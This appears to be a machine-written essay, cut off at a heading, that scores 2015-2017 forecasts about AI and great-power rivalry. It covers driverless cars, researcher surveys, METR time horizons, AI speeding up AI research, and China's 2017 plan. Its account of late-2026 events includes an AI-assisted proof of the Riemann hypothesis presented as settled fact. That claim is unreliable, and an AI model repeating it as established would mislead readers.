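# How forecasts from 2015 to 2017 about AI and great-power rivalry have held up

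## What was predicted between 2015 and 2017, and how to score it

Between 2015 and 2017, scientists, think tanks, defence officials and heads of state made the first widely read claims about how artificial intelligence (AI) would change the rivalry among the United States, China and Russia. Some claims included dates and figures, while others, like Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, had neither. Almost ten years later, events have settled many of these claims, but others are about as open as they were.

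The claims drew on rapid improvements in deep learning that began around 2012. In deep learning, a network of many layers of simple numerical units learns a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. In 2012 a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the object in a photograph. Its five best guesses missed the right label on about 15 percent of the images, against 26 percent for the runner-up. By 2015 the winner's error rate was under 4 percent. Deep learning was also improving speech recognition and machine translation.

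The result that became known outside the field came from AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. Go has too many possible positions for the search methods that had won at chess, and many specialists thought a win over a top professional was ten years off. AlphaGo learned first from some 30 million positions in games between strong human players and then from games against versions of itself. One network proposed likely moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. The program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. A very large audience in China watched the match, which later became a common explanation there for the government's interest in AI.

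Relations among the three states worsened in the same years. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the United States and the European Union responded with sanctions. China was building military bases on reefs in the South China Sea. In January 2017 US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had interfered in the presidential election, and in December the Trump administration called China and Russia revisionist powers in its National Security Strategy.

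Analysts disagreed about how much AI would matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for members of the US Congress, mentions a small number who expected minimal impact on combat and a larger number who expected at least an evolutionary effect, and perhaps a revolutionary one. Most of the forecasts that people still quote came from the larger group.

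### The main documents

- July 2015: AI and robotics researchers call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, in a letter that the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, publishes (the 2015 open letter).
- December 2015: Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defence, explains the Third Offset, a plan to keep the American military edge through AI and autonomy, in a speech in Washington.
- October to December 2016: the Obama White House issues three reports on AI, one of them a national research plan.
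- May 2017: De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, advise small and medium-sized militaries, with money from the Dutch defence ministry.
- July 2017: Greg Allen and Taniel Chan publish "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" at Harvard's Belfer Center (the Harvard study).
- 20 July 2017: China's State Council releases its New Generation AI Development Plan (China's 2017 plan), with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030.
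- September 2017: Putin makes his remark about AI and world rule.
- November 2017: Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, gives a timetable for China's catch-up at a Washington conference.
- November 2017: Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, describes China's plans for military AI for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

### Four kinds of statement, five verdicts

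Later events can test only some of the statements in these documents. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, so events can show it to be right or wrong. A target is a goal that a government sets for itself, like the three dated goals in China's 2017 plan. Governments sometimes set goals they doubt they can reach in order to mobilize money and officials, so a missed target does not show that anybody misjudged the future. A target therefore counts only as met or missed.

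A conditional warning is a prediction that something bad will happen if somebody takes, or fails to take, a stated step. For example, the 2015 open letter predicted an arms race if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Such a warning gets a score only if its condition held. Recommendations get no score, because no event makes advice true or false, but the reasons behind them may contain forecasts that should be scored.

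Sorting statements this way takes some care, because they can change from one kind to another as people repeat them. For example, a Washington briefing can easily present a goal from a Chinese planning document as a forecast that China will reach it.

A forecast usually has more than one part. Direction is what changes and which way. Timing is the date, if the forecaster gave one. Mechanism is the stated cause or route: who brings the change about, and by what means. A forecaster can get the direction right and miss on both of the others, and with technology that is a common outcome, because most forecasts of the form "machines will do more of this" come true sooner or later. For this reason a right direction does not rescue a forecast whose event never arrived. The verdicts, as of December 2026, are these:

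- Right: the event happened, by the date and by the route that the forecaster gave.
- Partly right: the event happened, but late, by another route, or only in part.
- Wrong: the date passed and the event had still not happened by December 2026, or events went the other way.
- Not yet due: the date lies after December 2026, or the forecaster gave none and the event has not happened.
- Cannot be scored: reasonable readings of the words give opposite answers, or nobody has the information to check.

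A forecast with no date cannot be wrong just because the event happens late, so it deserves less credit than a dated forecast when it turns out to be right.

### A worked example: driverless cars by 2021

Allen and Chan reported in the Harvard study that carmakers expected to sell fully autonomous vehicles by 2021. Their source was a Ford press release of 16 August 2016, which Electrek (2016) reprinted. Ford said it intended to have a "high-volume" vehicle for ride sharing in 2021 that met level 4 on the scale of SAE, an engineering society. A level 4 car drives itself with no human as backup, but only under set conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city.

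Durbin (2016) reported for the Associated Press, in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, that BMW, Intel and the camera maker Mobileye also planned an autonomous car by 2021. Their car would have a steering wheel, while Ford's would have no steering wheel or pedals. Ford planned to supply its car to ride-hailing services first and sell it to consumers later.

The predicted direction was right. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel and has grown quickly. In February, Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported 500,000 paid rides a week in ten markets by spring. After openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, Compton (2026) counted 14 cities in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major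 US cities*. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analysed state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day. The cars carried no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove.

The date was wrong, since no carmaker sold a fully autonomous vehicle in 2021. Waymo had opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, but that was one small service, and Waymo does not make cars. Ford stopped funding Argo AI, the start-up building its driving system, in October 2022. Tesla has kept promising private owners a car that needs no supervision. As of October 2026, the company was aiming for the second quarter of 2027, and only for owners' cars that join its taxi fleet within fixed areas, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi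 zones* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla also says it may sell the Cybercab, its two-seater without a steering wheel, to private buyers before the end of 2026, but according to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026), those buyers could not yet use it.

Allen and Chan's wording was less accurate than Ford's about how driverless cars would arrive. "Sell" suggests private ownership, which has not happened. Ford's managers correctly expected fleets to come first and private owners later. Raj Nair, Ford's chief technical officer, said the company skipped driver assistance because its engineers could not find a way to keep a half-idle driver ready to take over, so they decided to remove the driver. Waymo's cars work on the same principle. A consultant whom Durbin interviewed compared Ford's choice to going "all in" in Las Vegas, which also proved accurate for Ford.

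The claim in the Harvard study is therefore wrong, though its direction was right. Ford's own plan, if read as a forecast about the industry, is partly right, because driverless ride-hailing did arrive at volume, but some years late and from another company. The two statements differ by little more than a paraphrase but get different verdicts, so scoring has to start from the forecaster's own words wherever they survive.

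### Why there are no Brier scores here

For forecasts that come with probabilities, the Brier score is a better measure than five verbal grades. Forecasting researchers use this score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Somebody who answers "50 percent" to every question scores 0.25.

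Suppose two forecasters answer the same three questions, and the first two events happen while the third does not.

| Event | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Certain forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | happened (1) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | happened (1) | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | did not happen (0) | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.153 | | 0.333 |

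Both forecasters thought all three events more likely than not, and both were right about two, so counting correct predictions cannot distinguish them. The Brier score can, and it gives the certain forecaster a worse score than someone who assigns every event a 50 percent chance, which always scores 0.25. Scores in real use are often not far from 0.25. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, had logged 2,850 predictions by its staff as of March 2022 and reported an organisation-wide score of 0.217. Only 13 percent of those predictions looked four or more years ahead, whereas a claim made in 2017 about 2030 looks 13 years ahead.

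Forecasts from 2015 to 2017 almost never gave probabilities, and nobody can add them afterwards without inventing the result. Reading every "will" as 100 percent would penalise plain writing, and "likely" or "could" is even harder to convert because readers attach very different numbers to such words. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* faced this problem when using language models to find and grade predictions in published texts. It judged a Brier score inappropriate for them, but held that graded human judgement can still be informative. The models found over 70 percent of the predictions that human readers had found. Part of the shortfall arose because a model had merged several statements that the readers had counted separately, so even the number of predictions in a text depends on who counts them.

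### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

The largest check on forecasts of ten years or more is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. Carie Mullins and colleagues took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *Limits to Growth* and the first report of the UN's climate panel. They judged 761 clear enough to assess, and could establish what had happened for 435 of those. They then removed 12 extreme misses, which left 423.

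A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By that rule, 152 of the 423 forecasts succeeded, or 36 percent. Ford's five-year plan would have failed even with the extra eighteen months or so that the rule allows.

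| Method behind the forecast | Successes | Forecasts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 38 | 78 | 49% |
| Extending a trend described in words | 15 | 36 | 42% |
| Formal models | 41 | 107 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 128 | 31% |
| Asking experts | 10 | 58 | 17% |

Two other methods had only seven and eight forecasts, too few to mean much. Forecasts about technology succeeded 37 percent of the time, and forecasts about the economy 18 percent. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than forecasts for ten.

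Mullins compares these rates with a random guesser, who would succeed 21 percent of the time, and concludes that every method beats guessing. That conclusion isn't supported for expert opinion, whose rate of 10 in 58 is below the guesser's. The statistical test checked only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that a method was better. The 21 percent is also uncertain, because it assumes that a guessed event could fall anywhere in a span of 59 years, and a longer span would have made every method look better. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, did not find the random-guess comparison convincing either, as he wrote in a note to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He concluded that we can learn little from old forecasting exercises about whether long-range forecasting works, since most forecasters didn't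 say how confident they were and had little reason to expect that anyone would check.

The ranking of methods is the more useful finding, but the evidence on expert judgement is thin because nearly all the forecasts in that row come from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study. Most claims about AI and great-power rivalry from 2015 to 2017 were expert judgements or scenarios, the two lowest rows of the table.

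AI forecasting has a short and mostly poor record. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, judge that most earlier attempts were not very effective, but they name one exception. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in the best chess programs' ratings since 1965 and predicted that a program would pass the human champion in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May of that year. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors suspect this forecast succeeded because chess has an accepted rating scale, which "machine intelligence" lacks.

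Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed older AI forecasts from the original sources and offers impressions instead of a hit rate. In his reading, the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The closest thing to a sample from that period is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of these, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent within 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. The first group's forecast had failed by 1992. The second group's deadline passed in 2022, but scoring its forecast fairly requires first settling what "adult human level" meant.

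### Wording, hindsight and fame

Vague wording is the biggest obstacle to scoring forecasts. Muehlhauser's 2019 essay cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in one decade if wide access means thousands of people, and in a different decade if it means billions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two events sound similar to a layperson, but the dates are 69 years apart. The words "lead", "dominate" and "arms race" are similarly vague in the documents of 2015 to 2017. A claim can still be scored if every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer.

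Readers who know how things turned out tend to find the outcome in an old sentence that was compatible with several, or to remember an old forecast as sillier than it was. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, famously wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But Muehlhauser found that, a few lines later, Simon said people would keep the advantage in flexible manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. An even better-known forecast, attributed to Marvin Minsky in 1970, promised a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". It comes from a *Life* magazine article full of errors, and Minsky denied having said it. Scoring a forecast should therefore start with establishing what its words meant, in their context and at their date, before looking up what happened.

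Well-known forecasts are also a skewed sample, because people tend to cite those that support their view of whether long-range forecasting works. Even fairly broad collections are skewed. About 70 percent of the AI forecasts in the collection that Muehlhauser examined in 2016 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The claims from 2015 to 2017 that people still quote were selected in a similar way, so the percentage judged right would not measure how well analysts of the period could forecast.

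The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoided most of these traps. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) reprinted the list unaltered, added a column for what had happened since, and promised to try to do the same every January for 32 years.

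## How fast AI would advance, and whether a lead would feed on itself

Most strategic forecasts from 2015 to 2017 depend on an assumption about how fast AI would improve, but few forecasters argued for theirs. In the Harvard study, Allen and Chan said they expected rapid progress for at least another decade. They thought human-level general AI, which could do the full range of human mental work, was several decades away.

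The Obama White House took a similar view of general AI. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), its National Science and Technology Council agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. That estimate is the only forecast in the council's argument. It concluded that long-term concerns about general AI should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should take almost the same near-term steps whether or not the fears were justified, starting with the safety and security of systems already in use.

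The two halves of the assumption have not held up equally well. AI progress did continue, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures of capability and found that it sped up around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Allen and Chan's decade ends in July 2027, so only a sudden halt in progress in the next seven months could make them wrong on this point.

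"Several decades" presumably means at least two, so the other half of the assumption would be wrong if general AI arrived before about 2037. It is too early to judge that half too. But it relied on expert opinion, and experts have since changed their predicted dates substantially.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

The best record of that opinion is the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 percent) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views would not be more likely to reply. Those who replied had somewhat fewer citations and fewer years in the field than those who did not.

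The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance of reaching it would be 10, 50 and 90 percent. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 50 percent chance by 2061.

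The answers depended heavily on wording. Some respondents were instead asked when labour would be fully automated, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people can. Logically this is nearly the same event, but the 50 percent date was 122 years away instead of 45. Respondents who named a year for a given probability also expected machine intelligence about 29 percent sooner than those who named a probability for a given year.

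The most interesting result for a debate about great powers is the gap between countries. Respondents who took their first degree in China gave a median of 28 years until general AI, while those who took it in the United States gave 76. American officials who polled only American-trained researchers would therefore have received a median forecast in the 2090s. Citation counts and seniority made no clear difference to the forecasts. Grace and colleagues did not explain the gap between countries.

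The researchers also expected their own job to be among the last automated. Their median estimates for automating the work of an AI researcher ranged from 80 years among those educated in Europe to 124 years among those educated in North America, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgeons.

### The dated tasks

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks, and respondents expected 20 of them to be feasible within ten years, by mid-2026. Many of these forecasts can already be checked. The dates below are medians, so even if the forecasts were good, some tasks should arrive early and others late.

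| Task | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2019 | Humans were still winning the annual contest in 2019 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot could do this by 2022 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of players in 2019, but not the very best |
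| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 |
| Assemble any Lego set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 | No robot could do this by 2024 |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the standard set of 57 games in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-4 got the top grade in a US history exam with essays in 2023 |
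| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university maths contest | 2050 | In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best student had 90 |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | AI proved major theorems in 2026, with human guidance |

The researchers' forecasts were too late for work with text, code and mathematics, by a quarter of a century for the Putnam mathematics competition, and too early for manual work. They had expected a robot to fold shirts 28 years before a program could compete with the best mathematics students. The order in which abilities arrived may matter more than the average error, because a general would plan differently for a program that reasons well than for a robot that handles objects badly.

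The task in the last row has not been done as the survey worded it, though the hardest part of it seems to have been. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude produced it with Alpöge as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Lean's community certified the proof the next day. Hardly anyone in 2016 would have expected this by 2026. But the survey's task required a machine to work routinely, autonomously and on theorems it had come up with itself. Here the conjecture was Riemann's, and Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

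### How the expert dates moved

Experts' forecasts changed little between 2016 and 2022, though some experts became more cautious. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) reports that among people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The median was 2060 for a new sample in 2019 and again in the 2022 survey.

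*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 saw a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 50 percent date had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but it came forward by thirteen years in the 2023 survey, the first since ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. The date for the full automation of labour came forward by 48 years. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. The 2047 date is also close to what Asian-educated respondents had said in 2016.

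Forecasters who study the question full-time expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, tracks a milestone it calls the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all of the forecasters put this in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. As late as August, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it an even chance of coming before 2029. The 2016 respondents had put the automation of AI research around the end of this century or later. It should be clear soon whether the 2027 forecast is right.

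### Time horizons

Since 2025 the most cited measure of AI progress has been the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR records how long experts take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours, and it usually works several times faster than the person would.

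In METR's first data, from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

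Even people who work on the measure have had trouble forecasting it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new Claude model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too low. The November figure was close to 24 hours, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

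The measure is weakest for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in METR's January 2026 set, only five had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. The plausible range for that 12-hour result ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are cleaner than real work. They come with full instructions and a result that a program can check, and the human times are for skilled people who are new to the project.

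Models do less well on work without a checkable answer. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The list of things models can't do has kept getting shorter, which weakens the case for "several decades", though its defenders can still cite results like these and the robots.

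### How a lead could reinforce itself

The Harvard study also described a scenario in which a country's lead in AI speeds up its own innovation, so that the lead reinforces itself. A rival a year behind might then never catch up. The British statistician I. J. Good had already described such an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Of the researchers surveyed in 2016, half called the intelligence explosion argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29 percent called it likely or quite likely.

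The loop starts when a company uses its AI to do part of its research. The research finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce a more capable model from the same compute. That model then does a larger part of the next round of research. Each improvement makes research faster, but it also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. If the speedup is the larger effect, every round is quicker than the last and progress accelerates without limit, but if the added difficulty is larger, the company gets a temporary boost and then slows again.

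*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a rough calculation of how much AI must help before overall progress doubles. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each adds one unit a year, for a total of two. To reach four while compute still adds one, algorithms must add three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed more than compute to begin with, the factor is closer to 2.5.

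Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model from economics in which the output of research is the square root of labour times experimental compute. With compute held fixed, doubling the output takes four times the labour. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra raises that fourfold estimate to about tenfold. For a company's AI to advance twice as fast, each researcher would have to do about ten days' work in one. A large gain in coding productivity can therefore produce a small gain in progress.

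### What the AI companies report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published figures on AI's share of their research, and the figures disagree.

Anthropic reports the highest figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to the company's securities filing, as reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code that month, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the second-quarter figure at 8 times, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The two figures may not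 count quite the same thing, but a jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter suggests that lines of code are a poor measure of research speed.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

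Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to contradict this when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

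The only detailed outside check concerns Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before and, tentatively, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimated speedup ranges widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is only 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment,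 thinks it shows that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company has told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

The strongest case against reading too much into such results comes from the writer and technologist Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared AI companies' records of everyday use with what METR's trend implies. At a success rate of 80 percent, the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September. OpenAI's internal figures gave 12 minutes, and Google's gave 9 minutes. Critics replied that Anthropic may be ahead, and that some tasks in the companies' records may be impossible for anyone. The second reply is a serious objection to the 80 percent figures, because a modest share of impossible tasks can reduce the horizon to almost nothing. It is a weaker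 objection to Naam's other observation, that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

These measures can all be accurate, because Anthropic rated who led the work, OpenAI counted successes on delegated tasks, Google followed a trend line, and METR estimated the pace of improvement on well-defined problems. Together they make it very likely that AI is now speeding up AI research somewhere. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, and nobody has shown that it is growing, as the feedback loop requires.

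### What would count as a national lead compounding

Evidence that one company is improving faster doesn't show that a country's lead is feeding on itself. Suppose the leading country is half a year ahead and its AI doubles its pace while the follower's pace stays the same. After a year, the leader has made two more years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one, so the gap has grown from half a year to a year and a half. If AI doubles the pace in both countries, the gap is still half a year's worth of progress at the old pace, but the follower can now cover it in three months, so a shared speed-up shortens the lead in calendar time.

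If a national lead in AI compounded, the gap would grow each year because the leader's AI could do research that the follower's could not. The results would also have to stay in the country, but they spread abroad through published papers, staff who change employers, open-weight models and theft. A larger supply of chips can also widen the gap, so a growing gap alone would not show that the lead was compounding.

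None of this was visible by December 2026. The best Chinese models were some months behind the American ones, and the three American companies disagreed on whether any acceleration was under way. The factor of 1.4 is probably a better guide for a country than the factor of 2, because it covers more of the field than one company. Allen and Chan gave no date, so it is too early to judge their claim about a self-reinforcing lead. They were right about the mechanism, which looks far less speculative than it did in 2017, but it has appeared inside companies, some of which compete with each other in the same country.

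### The economic forecasts

Allen and Chan thought AI might bring about a new industrial revolution. It is too early to judge that forecast, because they gave no date and ten years of slow growth wouldn't refute it. Output per person in Britain grew by well under 1 percent a year in the early decades of the first Industrial Revolution.

They also cited Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who suggested that a third of American men aged 25 to 54 might be out of work by mid-century. The share without a job was about 15 percent in 2016 and about 14 percent in 2025. The forecast still has more than twenty years left, but the share would have to more than double, and it hardly changed in the first decade.

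The median forecast in the 2016 survey was that machines would drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. As with Waymo's taxis, the service started on a few routes the company had mapped in advance, and human drivers still carry nearly all American road freight.

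## China: the 2017 plan and Eric Schmidt's timetable

Eric Schmidt made the best-known forecast of the period about which country would lead in AI. In November 2017 he was executive chairman of Alphabet and also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. That month he told a Washington conference of the Center for a New American Security that the Chinese would draw level with the United States by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025, and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030.

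Schmidt was summarising China's 2017 plan, which was then a little over three months old. According to Military.com's report *Google Exec*, he gave these dates and immediately added "The government said that", meaning the Chinese government. People often quote the dates as his own prediction.

### The plan's goals and Schmidt's version of them

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan, and Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published an English version, *Full Translation*, within two weeks. For each of its three dates, the plan sets a general goal and monetary targets for a "core" AI industry and for related industries.

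| Year | General goal in the plan | Core industry | Related industries | Schmidt's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI "in step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan | "caught up" |
| 2025 | "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan | "better than us" |
| 2030 | China is "the world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan | "dominate the industries" |

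At the exchange rate of the time, 150 billion yuan was about $22 billion and 10 trillion yuan about $1.5 trillion.

Schmidt's first date matches the plan closely, but his second does not. The State Council wanted to reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025 and to lead overall by 2030. Schmidt dropped the word "some" from the 2025 goal. Weeks later, in December, CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) went further and described the plan as an announcement that China would lead the world in AI technology by 2025, five years ahead of the State Council's date.

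The State Council was also franker about China's weaknesses than most American summaries of the plan. It claimed that China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition. But it admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software, and had far too few leading researchers.

In the same talk, Schmidt said he himself assumed that "our [U.S.] lead will continue over the next five years" and that China would then "catch up extremely quickly", according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*. The American lead would therefore last until at least late 2022, so he can't have expected China to draw level by 2020. Separately from this assumption, he repeated Beijing's dates, with the comment "Trust me. These Chinese people are good".

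The dates could also be read as a conditional warning, since *Google Exec* reported that China would surpass the United States by 2025 if America didn't change its mindset. Schmidt complained that the country had no national AI strategy, that the Trump administration wanted to cut basic science funding by $4.3 billion, and that its immigration rules kept out talented researchers from countries such as Iran. Congress raised research spending in 2018, and the White House issued an AI strategy in February 2019, but the immigration restrictions largely stayed. Because the United States changed only some of what Schmidt criticized, the conditional warning cannot be scored. The scoring below leaves out the condition, as almost everyone who has repeated the dates has done.

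### The sceptics of 2017 and 2018

CNAS reported that some people in the US military and Silicon Valley scoffed at the plan because they thought Chinese companies could only copy. The commentary countered that Chinese programmers routinely won machine-learning competitions, and that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had beaten human accuracy in speech recognition a year before any Western firm. Later events showed that the scoffers were wrong about Chinese engineers' ability.

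Other sceptics knew China well and doubted the plan for better reasons. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), an analysis by the plan's translators, noted a surge of showmanship, with nearly every mid-sized technology company promoting a self-driving car project. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, February 2018) pointed out that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, while the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion". A month later Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, scored the two countries on hardware, data, research and commercial activity. He gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33, with China ahead only in access to data.

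Ding's index was crude because it added very different quantities with equal weights. But it pointed to chips and money as China's weak spots, and they still are. Triolo and Goodrich were also right to look at companies first, since the models that later surprised Washington came from private firms.

### Had China caught up by 2020?

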